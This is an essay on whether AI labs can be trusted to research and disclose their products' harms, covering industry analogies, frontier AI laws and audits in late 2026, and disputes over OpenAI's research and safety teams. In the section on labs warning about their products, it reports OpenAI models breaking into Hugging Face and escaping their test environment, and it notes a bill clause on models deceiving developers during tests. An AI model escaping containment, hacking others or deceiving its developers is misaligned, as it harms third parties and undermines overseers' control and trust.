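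The analogy with Exxon is stronger for some social effects than for most technical faults. Some customers buy an AI model to hire fewer people, so a lab can't prevent the loss of junior jobs without removing part of what it sells. Attachment to a chatbot may be similar if attached users are the ones who keep paying.

The comparison also depends on who else can measure the harm. Doctors could examine smokers, and climate scientists could measure the temperature of the atmosphere, without the companies' permission. Bak-Coleman and colleagues write that the situation in technology is as if only oil companies had the data on how fossil fuels affect the climate, and had convincing legal reasons to keep it private. This describes the labs' usage records well, but it describes released models less well because outsiders can test those directly.

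Social media is the nearest parallel, and it suggests that leaks and lawsuits can reveal the truth, but they work slowly. More time passed between the Mercury study and the court filings than has passed since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Jennifer King, a privacy researcher at Stanford, told Bansal and Hendrix that the Meta settlement puts AI developers on notice that they won't have "5-7 years" to work out how to protect children.

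The settlement could also lead AI labs to do less research. Meta's internal research became evidence against it, and a cautious lawyer at a lab might conclude that it is safest not to run studies at all. Bak-Coleman and colleagues raise a similar worry about laws that force companies to release their research. They answer that a company willing to do research only if it stays secret deserves suspicion anyway.

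The settlement will give an independent auditor access to Meta's staff, systems and raw data, but it doesn't open the company's records to the public. Jeff Allen of the non-profit Integrity Institute pointed out that the states will apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential. According to Scientific American, the settlement also sets up a foundation to research teenagers' well-being online.

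### Labs that warn about their own products

The analogy is weakest where labs publish alarming findings about themselves. In July 2026 OpenAI announced that its advanced models had broken into Hugging Face, another AI company, during a test of their hacking skills. *Екзистенційні страхи формують дебати щодо штучного інтелекту* (Сизов, 2026), an article on a Ukrainian news site, recounts what followed. OpenAI later admitted that it could have reacted sooner and that its staff had not acted on signs that the models had escaped their test environment. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. In September Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, joined Elon Musk in urging the industry to slow down.

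These disclosures set the AI labs apart from the tobacco companies, which concealed their research for decades. They are evidence against the simple prediction that a lab will publish only what makes its product look safe. Some may have been hard to avoid, probably including the disclosure of a break-in at another company. But OpenAI gained nothing obvious by admitting that its own staff had missed the signs.

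Other warnings may benefit a company. A model that can break into a well-defended network is both dangerous and capable, and investors may care more about the capability. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, raises the possibility that the executives' warnings are hype, and observes that much the same people profit from investment in AI and in AI safety. If a lab did favour dramatic findings, its published research would exaggerate the danger instead of understating it, and readers have reason to worry about bias in either direction.

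Lennard's main point is that, whatever the executives believe, talk of extinction is "a highly convenient way to not address the already known harms". Lennard counts the damage done by data centres and the use of AI in war among these harms. Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, goes further and calls the idea that AI could destroy humanity a story "imposed by the AI industry itself". Ball overstates this, since academics have given the same warning, and many signed a public statement about it in 2023.

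In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, written for the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, Müller and Spielkamp argue that a company might find distant dangers easier to discuss because the prospect of superintelligence poses no near-term threat to profits. If people keep control of AI, the business carries on, and if they lose control, profits no longer matter. A company can therefore present itself as responsible by funding safety research without answering for harm it is doing now.

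They underrate how much a warning can hurt a company. AI companies' shares fell during September's wave of alarm, as Lennard acknowledges, and an executive who calls for a slowdown gives legislators a reason to impose one. Still, a company's candour about a future catastrophe is weak evidence that it will be candid about its electricity use.

The best direct evidence on present harms comes from *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025), which compared developers' reports on their own models with reports by outside evaluators. Many developers published no social-impact evaluations, and on average their reports were far less detailed than the outsiders'. Reporting also declined over time, particularly on bias, emissions and other environmental impacts. Only about 8% of developers' reports covered the labour of people who prepare data and moderate content. Outsiders rarely covered it either,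 perhaps because they can't see it.

This pattern fits the critics' account, but the profit motive can't explain all of it. Companies and non-profits that released models had the same average score for social-impact reporting, 0.56, while universities averaged 0.77 and governments 0.36. Some developers may lack the time, or see no reason to measure what nobody requires them to report. The effect on the public is much the same whether leaders are hiding something or have never thought to look, because the problem described in premise four arises in both cases.

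Not all the labs have been silent. Anthropic has described how criminals use Claude, and it has published the fall in its own junior hiring. Both disclosures count in its favour, especially the hiring study, because its result was unflattering and did not make Claude look powerful.

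## The case for outside rules and independent checks

Supporters of outside rules argue that people who could be harmed by an AI model should not have to depend on the goodwill of the executives who profit from it. A lab's investors and staff profit when a model sells, but much of the harm from a dangerous or disruptive model would fall on people who never chose to use it. Those people can't negotiate with the lab or take their business elsewhere.

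The argument for outside checks holds even if the executives are honest. A careful chief executive can leave or be overruled by investors, and anyone can misjudge a risk. If only the company has seen the evidence, nobody outside it can catch the mistake. According to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), outside assessment could reduce conflicts of interest and bring in wider expertise than internal review.

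### A rule that binds every lab

Careful labs may also want a rule, because it would remove the penalty for being careful alone. Suppose two labs compete, and thorough outside testing of a new model costs $100 million. A lab that skips the tests releases its model sooner and takes $1 billion of sales from a rival that ran them. It also expects to lose $300 million from accidents that testing would have prevented. Each lab's gain or loss then depends on what both do:

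| | Rival tests | Rival skips testing |
|---|---|---|
| Lab tests | −$100 million | −$1.1 billion |
| Lab skips testing | +$700 million | −$300 million |

A lab does better by skipping the tests whatever its rival does, so both skip them and each loses $300 million. If a law made both test, each would lose only $100 million.

The figures are invented, but they illustrate when a rule is needed. A lab would test voluntarily if it expected accidents to cost it more than $1.1 billion. Rules matter most for harms that fall mainly on other people, because those harms cost the company little.

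A rule helps in this way only if it binds the competitors that matter. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* warns that if American labs alone slowed down, Chinese models would eventually overtake theirs, and the same risks would come from China instead. It describes two remedies that Anthropic's Dario Amodei has proposed: restricting China's access to chips and American know-how, and making a deal with China to ban certain dangerous uses of AI. The prospect of Chinese labs pulling ahead is a serious objection to a law that halts development for a year, but a much weaker one to a duty to publish test results or admit an auditor, which takes a large lab little time.

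### Safety frameworks and incident reports

The lightest design leaves the research inside the lab but makes the lab publish some of it. The lab must publish and follow a safety framework that lists the dangers it tests for, sets the thresholds at which a capability counts as dangerous, and describes the safeguards. It must also report serious incidents to a government office by a deadline. Executives lose some control over what to publish but still make the other five decisions.

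Lawmakers in several places have settled on this design. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares US state bills with rules abroad and finds that safety frameworks, public disclosure and risk assessment recur across them. In the US, modest state bills of this kind became law while stricter ones failed.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, was the first such state law. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from ARI, an advocacy group that wants stronger rules, identifies three gaps. The law doesn't require anyone independent to verify what a lab reports. It also sets no minimum standard, so a lab could say it does almost nothing about a risk because it considers the risk unimportant. Finally, a lab can drop a commitment just by publishing a new policy.

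The bill also became milder in the legislature. Amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to *SB53 APCP Analysis* (2025), a summary prepared for legislators. They also removed labs' duty to publish risk assessments of models used only internally. The state's emergency services office gets confidential summaries instead. A lab's most advanced model is often one it hasn't released, so the public may learn less about the most important models than about others.

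The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models illustrates how a law's definition of an incident can matter more than its reporting deadline. California counts a loss of control over a model as an incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, would count any loss of control of a frontier model and give the lab 72 hours to report it. OpenAI told the European Union's AI Office about the break-in, according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, though LawAI is not certain that the EU's AI Act requires such reports.

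### Annual audits

An audit adds someone to check that a lab does what its framework promises. Under the FRONTIER Act it would work like this:

1. The lab hires an auditor with experience of AI safety. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result.
2. The lab gives the auditor access to staff, systems and unredacted records. It may restrict note-taking or insist that the auditor read sensitive material on its premises.
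3. The auditor reports on whether the lab substantially complied with its framework, describes any departures and assesses the lab's internal controls.
4. Within 30 days the lab publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

This kind of audit gives the lab less control over what outsiders see and what the public learns, because the lab must open its records to the auditor and publish the findings. The auditor also chooses the audit methods. But the lab still decides what to promise in its framework, so a lab that promised little could pass easily. The bill requires an official at the Department of Commerce to set minimum requirements for every framework, which is meant to prevent this.

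Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). California and New York have no such requirement, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Virginia has a law on independent verification organisations, but it places no obligations on labs.

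Some people who now work at labs have supported independent checks. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposed rigorous outside assessment of the leading companies' safety and security practices. Dean Ball, one of its co-authors, joined OpenAI six months later.

### Testing by outside evaluators

An auditor compares a lab's conduct with its promises, whereas an evaluator judges how dangerous the models are. *Senate No. 3224* (2026), a Massachusetts Senate amendment to an economic development bill, contains a detailed version of this design. Every 180 days, a large developer would publish a report on the catastrophic risks of its models. The report would have to cover unreleased models that the lab uses internally if they are materially more capable than anything it has released, and give enough evidence for a reasonable person to reach a similar conclusion.

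Outside evaluators would then examine the models at least once every 120 days. They could question the lab's staff and would have access to its most capable models. They would assess each type of catastrophic risk and how far the models can automate AI research. They would also review the lab's report and record where they disagreed with it.

This moves more decisions outside the lab than an audit does. Legislators choose the broad questions, the evaluators design the study, and the lab has to grant access. The evaluators also publish the report, with only limited redactions, and must say whether the lab's redactions were appropriate. The lab's executives still decide what to do about the result.

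Under the FRONTIER Act, a verifier licensed by the Department of Commerce would also check the largest labs. The verifier would report to the department at least every six months on whether a lab's safeguards were adequate. The lab would have 14 days to describe how it would fix any problems, and the verifier would have seven more to judge whether the fixes were enough. If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then order the lab to suspend the model, including its development and use inside the company. Outside such emergencies, the lab's executives would still decide whether to act.

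The verifier would apply an unusual standard. Safeguards are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of both. One natural way to write this is:

sum of (probability × size of each benefit) > sum of (probability × size of each catastrophe)

On this reading, a model with a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $1 trillion of damage would carry an expected loss of $1 billion, and benefits worth $2 billion would make it acceptable. The test is also lopsided because it weighs all of a model's expected benefits against only its catastrophic harms. Ordinary harms, such as lost jobs and lonelier users, would not count unless a verifier subtracted them when estimating the benefits.

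Neither text requires an outside evaluator to approve a model before release. Under the FRONTIER Act, a lab would have to publish its risk assessments by the time it released a model and disclose how much it had used outsiders to prepare them. It could release the model between verification reports. The department could demand an extra assessment after a major change, and the verifier would have seven days to report that an earlier finding no longer held. Both steps might come after customers had started using the model.

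Requiring approval before release would close this gap, but it would make the quality of the tests much more important. The Center for Democracy and Technology warns that it is still very hard to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to measure. A model could pass a poor test and be released with official approval. Part of the remedy is to check the evaluators, for example through a clearinghouse that compares their work.

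### Registration and ethics review

Frameworks, audits and evaluations help little with a study of how chatbots affect loneliness, because the risk is that the company will leave something out. Bak-Coleman and colleagues recommend two safeguards that are standard in medicine. Anyone who wanted to publish research on people would need approval from an independent ethics board, and companies could also be required to register each study.

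In the full version, a lab would file its question, methods and planned analysis in a public registry before collecting data. An ethics board outside the company would weigh the risks to participants and could demand changes, which would give it some control over the study's design. After running the study, the lab could still withhold the results, but anyone could see from the registry that they were missing.

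Journals could impose much of this without a new law. Bak-Coleman and colleagues report that journals routinely waive ethics approval for companies' studies, and have done so even for experiments intended to alter people's emotions or votes. Ending the exemption would protect participants and show what share of companies' studies are never published.

Registration can fail if nobody supervises the data. Meta and its academic partners registered their 2020 election studies in advance. One resulting paper disclosed about three dozen departures from its plan. Readers learned only later that Meta had also introduced 63 temporary measures against harmful content during the study period. Those measures reduced such content, so the studies examined an unusually clean version of the platform. Bak-Coleman and colleagues liken this to fitting air filters to factories only while someone measures their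 pollution.

Journals also have power only over companies that want to publish in them. AI labs publish much of their social-impact research on their own websites, so a registry would need legal backing to cover it. The law would have to require labs to register studies when work began, before they could try out designs in private, and an inspector would need to check the registry against the labs' records.

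### Releasing internal research after a delay

Another proposal would require labs to release internal studies of their products' effects after a fixed delay, perhaps a year. During that time, a lab could check the work and fix what it could. It could also redact the study to protect users' privacy, trade secrets and security. With a one-year delay, researchers could have read Meta's Mercury study in about 2021 instead of learning of it in 2025.

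Bak-Coleman and colleagues argue that most findings about technology's harms remain hidden as trade secrets and that new policies must make them public. Forced release would do this for completed studies, but it is hard to define what counts as a study. A formal experiment with a written report clearly would, but a chart that an analyst shows in a staff meeting might not, so managers could ask for more charts and fewer reports to avoid disclosure. Registration would help because an official could ask what had happened to each registered study.

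### An international scientific panel

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change offers a different model. It reviews published research and does none of its own. Scientists from many countries assess the work, state how confident they are in each conclusion and identify what nobody yet knows. Governments then approve a summary line by line. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly voted to create a 40-member scientific panel that would similarly bring together existing research on the risks, opportunities and impacts of AI.

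A panel like this can cover jobs and politics as well as catastrophes, and no single lab can choose its conclusions. It can also name gaps in the research and so influence which questions other people study. But it doesn't take any of the six decisions away from a lab. If labs publish mainly favourable studies, the panel will review a favourable selection. The panel would also need the labs to share usage data, so it would work best alongside registration or forced release.

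### The law in December 2026

Several US states now have laws on frontier AI, and stronger proposals are waiting. The table shows where they stood in early December 2026.

| Law or proposal | Status | Main duties | Does it require research on social effects? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework; report incidents within 15 days | No |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework; report incidents within 72 hours | No |
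| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027; audits begin in 2028 | Similar to California's and New York's, plus an annual independent audit | No |
| Massachusetts Section 164 | Passed by the Senate only; expires if not agreed by 5 January 2027 | Risk reports, annual audits and outside evaluation at least every 120 days | No, though the attorney general would look into evaluating lesser harms |
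| Federal FRONTIER Act | Introduced in July 2026 | Frameworks, incident reports, annual audits and licensed verifiers | No |
| Anthropic's draft federal bill | Leaked in October 2026; Anthropic promised changes | Outside evaluation without licensing of evaluators | No sign of it in press reports |
| EU code of practice | In use; companies choose whether to sign | Risk assessment, with reports and external evaluation | Partly, where a social harm is a "systemic risk" |

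The New York law applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and carries fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

Massachusetts could soon have what Ryan (2026), in *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown*, calls the most stringent state AI safeguards in the country. But the legislature may not pass them, as Mendelsohn (2026) explains in *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*. On 8 July, the state's House voted 148 to 2 for an economic development bill that has nothing about frontier AI. The Senate passed its own version on 24 July, with the AI rules in Section 164. Six legislators have been trying to reconcile the two since 30 July and still had no agreement on 3 December. If both chambers don't pass a common text by 5 January 2027, the bill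 expires when the session ends.

Anthropic and several safety groups backed the Massachusetts text, while OpenAI and Google opposed it, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*. OpenAI prefers the Illinois approach and warned of "fragmented oversight". MHTC, a business group, asked the negotiators in its *Letter to Legislative Leaders on EcoDev Bill* (2026) to drop any provisions that would make Massachusetts "a regulatory outlier".

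Complying with several state laws costs money, but a lab could reuse much of the work. *AI Audits*, a memo comparing state bills with the EU code, suggests that a lab could build one report around the code's requirements and adapt it to meet audit rules in Illinois and Michigan. A federal law could also replace these state laws, and the argument in Congress is partly about what the states would give up in return. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would have overridden state laws for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. A safety group said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

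Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act in July, with Trahan among its five original cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The bill's duties grow with company size. A lab must have an annual audit once it exceeds $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over three years. The thresholds for a licensed verifier are $5 billion and $10 billion. Congress has moved slowly. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

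Anthropic circulated a rival bill in Congress, and Politico published it in October. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Under Anthropic's bill, evaluators would not need a licence, so a lab might be able to choose a friendly or inexperienced one. The government could block a model only by persuading a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, whereas the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce issue an order directly. Anthropic's draft would also have overridden some state laws. The company said that wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

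There is a reasonable case for involving a court, since a government with the power to suspend models could use it against a company it disliked. But the episode shows a weakness in relying on labs to propose their own rules. Anthropic had backed strict evaluation in Massachusetts a few months earlier and was still free to ask Congress for something looser.

### Catastrophes, but not hiring or loneliness

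All the US laws and bills in the table deal with disasters. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in damage, through weapons, cyberattacks or AI acting without human oversight. The FRONTIER Act uses the same thresholds and requires the harm to come from a single incident. New York's bill originally covered events that killed or seriously injured more than 100 people or did at least $1 billion in damage, as the Kiowa County Press reported before the governor signed the bill.

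A fall in junior hiring could cost young workers far more than $1 billion without meeting any of these definitions, because it would not arise from one incident or involve a weapon or cyberattack. The FRONTIER Act also excludes falls in share prices from the damage it counts. Its annual audits and verifiers' reports would not show the public whether a chatbot made teenagers lonelier.

Among the US texts, the Massachusetts Senate's amendment comes closest to looking beyond catastrophic harms. It would have the attorney general explore whether to license evaluators for lesser harms, such as personal injury and property damage, and report to two legislative committees. That might eventually lead to checks on how chatbots affect mental health, but it would not require labs to study anything in the meantime.

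The European Union's rules reach further. The AI Act's definition of systemic risk includes serious effects on public health, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The code of practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply with the Act, requires signatories that make the most advanced models to assess four risks. The US laws also cover three of them: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The fourth is a social effect, harmful manipulation, such as using AI to distort the beliefs of large populations. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, but the company makes the first judgement about which ones qualify. A company that decided its effect on junior hiring was not a systemic risk would not have to study it.

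Executives therefore still decide much for themselves even where these laws apply. They choose almost every research question about social effects, set its budget and staff, and can keep the results private. On safety, they write their own frameworks within whatever minimum the law sets, and decide how to respond to most findings. Extending the safety laws to social effects wouldn't necessarily solve this, because a threshold of 50 deaths fits the harm a weapon can do better than harm to a labour market. A social-impact law might instead require labs to register their studies and release them after a delay, or to give a public body the data to run its own studies.

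### What experts wanted in 2023

Support for outside checks predates all of these laws. In spring 2023, for *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) at the Centre for the Governance of AI invited 92 experts from labs, universities and civil society to give their views on what labs trying to build AGI should do. The 51 who replied rated 50 statements on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

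Almost all respondents (98%) somewhat or strongly agreed with third-party audits of models, and the average score was 1.8. Lab staff supported the proposals no less than outsiders did. They averaged 1.54 across all 50 statements, compared with 1.36 for civil society and 1.16 for academics, though the differences on individual statements were not statistically significant.

Respondents were less enthusiastic about some other ways of involving outsiders. Telling a government before releasing a model scored 0.9, letting labs scrutinise one another scored 0.7, and notifying other labs scored 0.4. Almost all respondents (98%) also agreed that labs should review research internally before publishing it, the power that worries critics of the labs' social-impact research.

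The survey records opinions from three years ago, before the models and laws now in dispute. The researchers selected people for their expertise in AGI safety and governance, so the sample may have favoured precautions from the start. A majority supported 49 of the 50 practices, which makes agreement on any single one less impressive. The researchers also asked what labs should do, and someone can think that a lab should hire an auditor without wanting a law to compel it. Still, lab employees were among those who endorsed outside audits, so it is hard to argue that the idea is imposed by people who don't understand the labs.

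### Would legal duties stop labs from looking?

If a lab must report every problem it finds, its lawyers may advise it to look for fewer. Meta employees alleged that company lawyers gave such advice about research on children, even though no law required Meta to publish its studies. A badly designed rule could make this worse. If a law required labs to release internal research on loneliness but did not require them to do any, a lab could comply by cancelling the research, and the public would know less than before.

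Parts of the FRONTIER Act could give labs a reason not to look for problems. The 72-hour deadline for reporting an incident begins when a lab knows enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred, and a lab with poor monitoring might never reach that point. Other parts of the bill reduce this incentive. If a model deceives its developer during a test designed to provoke deception, the deception doesn't count as an incident, so a lab can run such tests without having to report the deception they provoke. A lab isn't liable for an inaccurate statement if the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. Incident reports go to the government in confidence, which makes labs less afraid to file them but prevents outside researchers from learning from them.

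The best protection is to require labs to look for problems, or to let someone else look. Under the Massachusetts text, a lab could not avoid bad news by cancelling its own tests, because outside evaluators would examine its models anyway. An auditor who reviews internal controls can also report that a lab has stopped monitoring something. The objection is therefore much weaker against safety laws that require testing than against a law that only requires disclosure.

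Social-impact research has no such protection yet. A legislature that wanted labs to release their findings on jobs or loneliness would first have to make sure someone was doing the research. It could require each large lab to commission a regular outside study of a named effect, such as hiring among its business customers. It could also pay a university or statistics office to do the study and require the lab to supply the data. The lab might still cut back its voluntary research, which would be a loss, but the required study would go ahead even if executives expected to dislike the result.

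## What labs have done when findings or safety work clashed with business

The new laws leave most social-impact research to the labs' discretion, so the best guide to how executives will treat unwelcome findings is how they have treated them before. Outsiders know only part of that history, because they usually learn of a dispute when someone resigns, leaks a message or talks to a reporter. They seldom hear about a manager who approved an awkward paper without objection, or a researcher who backed down and stayed.

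Most of the known disputes happened at OpenAI. It may treat its researchers worse than its rivals do, or it may attract more reporters and have more former employees willing to talk. The cases show what can happen inside a lab, but not how often it happens or which lab behaves worst.

### Which questions the labs study

Published papers give a wider view than leaks do, since all the big labs publish some research. Strauss and colleagues began with 9,439 papers on generative AI. They searched titles and abstracts for words such as "safety", "bias" and "oversight", then asked an OpenAI model whether each match concerned safety or reliability, which left 1,178 papers. An OpenAI model also put each paper into one of eight categories, again using only the title and abstract. Each institution got credit for a paper in proportion to its share of the authors.

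The companies devoted a larger share of their generative AI papers to safety and reliability than the universities did, 16% compared with 12%. But they concentrated on alignment and testing, which mostly deal with a model before its release. They published little on policy or on harm after release, and left research on ethics and bias almost entirely to the universities.

Strauss and colleagues also used OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 to estimate what share of the testing papers dealt with AI after its release, for example by studying users or monitoring a live product. The estimated share was only about 15% to 35%, apparently with little difference between companies and universities. The estimate is rough because both models left many papers unclassified.

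The companies and universities differ more when the papers are grouped by subject. These rates come from dividing Strauss and colleagues' counts for each subject by each group's total output:

| Subject | Company papers per 1,000 | University papers per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, such as invented facts and coding errors | 16 | 8 |
| Medicine | 6 | 15 |
| Misinformation | 5 | 15 |
| Finance | 6 | 10 |
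| Behaviour, such as persuasion and flattery | 4 | 4 |

The first and third rows fit a commercial explanation. Customers complain when a chatbot invents a fact or writes broken code, so a company gains by studying those errors. Most people who believe a fake news story aren't the company's customers. But the rates are based on only 24 company papers on accuracy and eight on misinformation. The last row doesn't fit the explanation, because the universities studied AI's influence on behaviour about as rarely as the companies did. Strauss and colleagues found no paper from either group on addiction to chatbots or relationships with them.

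Researchers' beliefs also affect what they study. Strauss and colleagues blame the labs' neglect of released products on commercial incentives, but also on a belief that the model itself is the main danger and that unlikely catastrophes deserve great weight. Someone who believed a model might escape human control would want to study it before release, even if they worked at a charity. A lab's choice of research questions is therefore weak evidence of business pressure unless someone inside describes how managers made the choice.

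Counting papers has other limits. It gives a short note the same weight as a year-long experiment. Strauss and colleagues also left out system cards, the reports that labs publish with new models, which describe much of the labs' testing. Their data lacked the full record of an OpenAI paper with 13,000 citations. Each paper could have only one category, so some well-known work on flattery was classified as alignment.

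The biggest limit is that nobody can count unpublished research. Google DeepMind's output of papers fell steeply between 2023 and 2024. Strauss and colleagues cite a press report that the company might be holding papers back for competitive reasons, but they add that it had shifted from pure research towards its Gemini products. Output also fell at Microsoft and several universities. A reader can't tell from the counts alone whether Google DeepMind was doing less research or publishing less of it.

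### OpenAI's economists

Tom Cunningham, an economist on OpenAI's economic research team, left the company in September 2025. Three months later, Wired reported that OpenAI had become more guarded about publishing research on the economic harm AI might do, such as job losses. Wired's four unnamed sources said that at least two members of the team had quit over the issue, according to Landymore in *OpenAI Researcher Quits, Saying Company Is Hiding the Truth*.

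Cunningham wrote in a farewell message to colleagues that the team faced a conflict between doing serious research and serving as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025). An outside economist who had worked with OpenAI anonymously told Wired that the company increasingly published work that glorified its technology.

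Soon after Cunningham left, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wrote to staff about the complaint. He said OpenAI should still talk about hard subjects but also build solutions. He argued that people expect the company "to take agency for the outcomes" because it puts AI into the world.

Kwon has a point, because a company that causes a problem ought to help solve it. But if a team has to find a remedy before it can publish evidence of a problem, some problems could go unreported. A government could use early evidence that AI was reducing junior hiring even if OpenAI had no remedy. Kwon's published remarks don't make clear whether he meant to impose such a condition.

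OpenAI denied suppressing research. Its spokesman, Rob Friedlander, told Wired that the company had widened its economic research since hiring Ronnie Chatterji as chief economist, and that the team studied disruption as well as benefits. This doesn't quite answer the complaint, because a company can expand its research while making it harder to publish bad news.

The team's reporting line gave critics another reason to worry. Chatterji reported to Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*. Lehane had worked for President Bill Clinton and later for Airbnb and Coinbase, and was known as an expert in damage control. The executive in charge of OpenAI's relations with governments therefore also managed the economists whose findings could make those relations harder, though this does not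 prove that he changed any study.

The accusation is serious, and Cunningham's message is better evidence for it than the anonymous remarks because he saw the team's work from the inside. *Tom Cunningham*, a profile from METR, the organisation he joined afterwards, says he had co-written research on how people use ChatGPT, so he wasn't hostile to research that showed OpenAI's product in use. But none of these accounts names a study that OpenAI blocked or a result that it changed. Without an example, outsiders can't judge whether managers suppressed sound work, rejected weak work, or made the process so tiresome that economists stopped proposing certain subjects.

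Since then OpenAI has asked outside economists to do some of the work. In 2026 it invited proposals, due by 5 July, for an Economic Research Exchange to produce "credible external evidence" on AI's economic impact. An academic with a permanent post can publish an unwelcome result at less personal risk than an employee. But OpenAI still chooses among the proposals, partly by how well they fit the Exchange's priorities.

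### Earlier disputes over publication

Miles Brundage, who led policy research at OpenAI, complained about its limits on publishing before Cunningham did. When he left in October 2024, he said that so many people now reviewed the company's output that he found it hard to publish on all the topics he cared about. His complaint was more about caution in a famous company than about any one finding. Fortune (2024) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had rebuked Helen Toner, then a board member, for co-writing a safety paper that implicitly criticised the company.

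The best-known case is that of Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's AI ethics team. She lost her job in December 2020 in a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models, including their energy use and the biases they pick up from text. Managers told her to withdraw the paper or remove Google employees' names from it. She set conditions for staying, and Google replied that it accepted her resignation. Gebru says Google fired her. Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, said the paper had ignored relevant work.

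Google failed to keep the paper from the public. Some of Gebru's co-authors worked at the University of Washington, and the paper appeared in 2021 as *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. It drew on published research, so finishing it required nothing from Google. An economist who studies a lab's private usage records is in a weaker position, because she can't take the data with her when she leaves the lab.

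### OpenAI's safety teams

OpenAI has also broken up or rearranged several of the teams that studied AGI's dangers and wider effects.

| Team | Purpose | What happened | Where the work or staff went |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | Find ways to control AI far more capable than people | Dissolved in May 2024 | Wider research groups |
| AGI Readiness | Advise on how prepared OpenAI and the world were for AGI | Disbanded in October 2024 | Other teams, with economic research going to Chatterji |
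| Mission Alignment | Promote OpenAI's aim that AGI should benefit everyone | Disbanded by February 2026 | Other teams |
| Preparedness | Assess whether models could cause a catastrophe | Disbanded in July 2026, according to the Financial Times; OpenAI denies it | Leaders for each type of risk |

Superalignment's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left as the team closed. Fortune (2024) described months of tension over safety at OpenAI since the board briefly removed Altman in November 2023. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had resigned in April 2024, told Fortune (2024) that August that about 30 people had been working on AGI safety at OpenAI and only about 16 remained. He described people giving up one by one rather than a purge. The figures are the estimate of one critic, but losing nearly half the safety staff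 would matter more than closing one team.

OpenAI disbanded its AGI Readiness team when Brundage, who led it, left. This moved the team's economic research under Chatterji, into the part of the company that Cunningham later criticised.

OpenAI set up a small team called Mission Alignment in September 2024. The team had closed by 12 February 2026, according to *OpenAI restructures mission alignment team, appoints Joshua Achiam as 'Chief Futurist'* (Panda, 2026). Platformer found that its seven employees had moved to other teams. Achiam, who had led the team before becoming chief futurist, had left OpenAI by mid-August, along with its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, and its head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, according to *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (Axios, 2026). Bakalar had been at OpenAI for less than a year.

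### The dispute over Preparedness

The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July, a few weeks after the company's models broke into Hugging Face. The team had assessed whether models could cause catastrophes and designed ways to contain them. OpenAI divided responsibility for dangers such as biological weapons and hacking among senior staff in existing teams. *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* (Dent, 2026) gave a similar account.

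An OpenAI spokesperson disputed the Financial Times report, saying "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). The spokesperson said that OpenAI had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI that improves itself, all reporting to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report when The Next Web updated its article on 18 August.

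In both accounts, different people now lead the work on different dangers, but the accounts differ on whether those people still form a team. This is partly a question of wording, but the answer affects whether anyone has the job of comparing the risks and telling executives that a model is too dangerous overall. OpenAI's reply suggests that Jain has that job, but it doesn't establish whether she can delay a release that executives want.

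Splitting up a safety team can make it more effective. A biologist who works beside the people building a model can point out a problem while it is still easy to fix, but engineers may never read careful warnings from a separate department. The Next Web notes that many security organisations have spread out their staff for this reason. But these specialists may report to a manager whose main task is to ship the product, which may make it harder for them to object. Jain's position would reduce this risk if the specialists really report to her.

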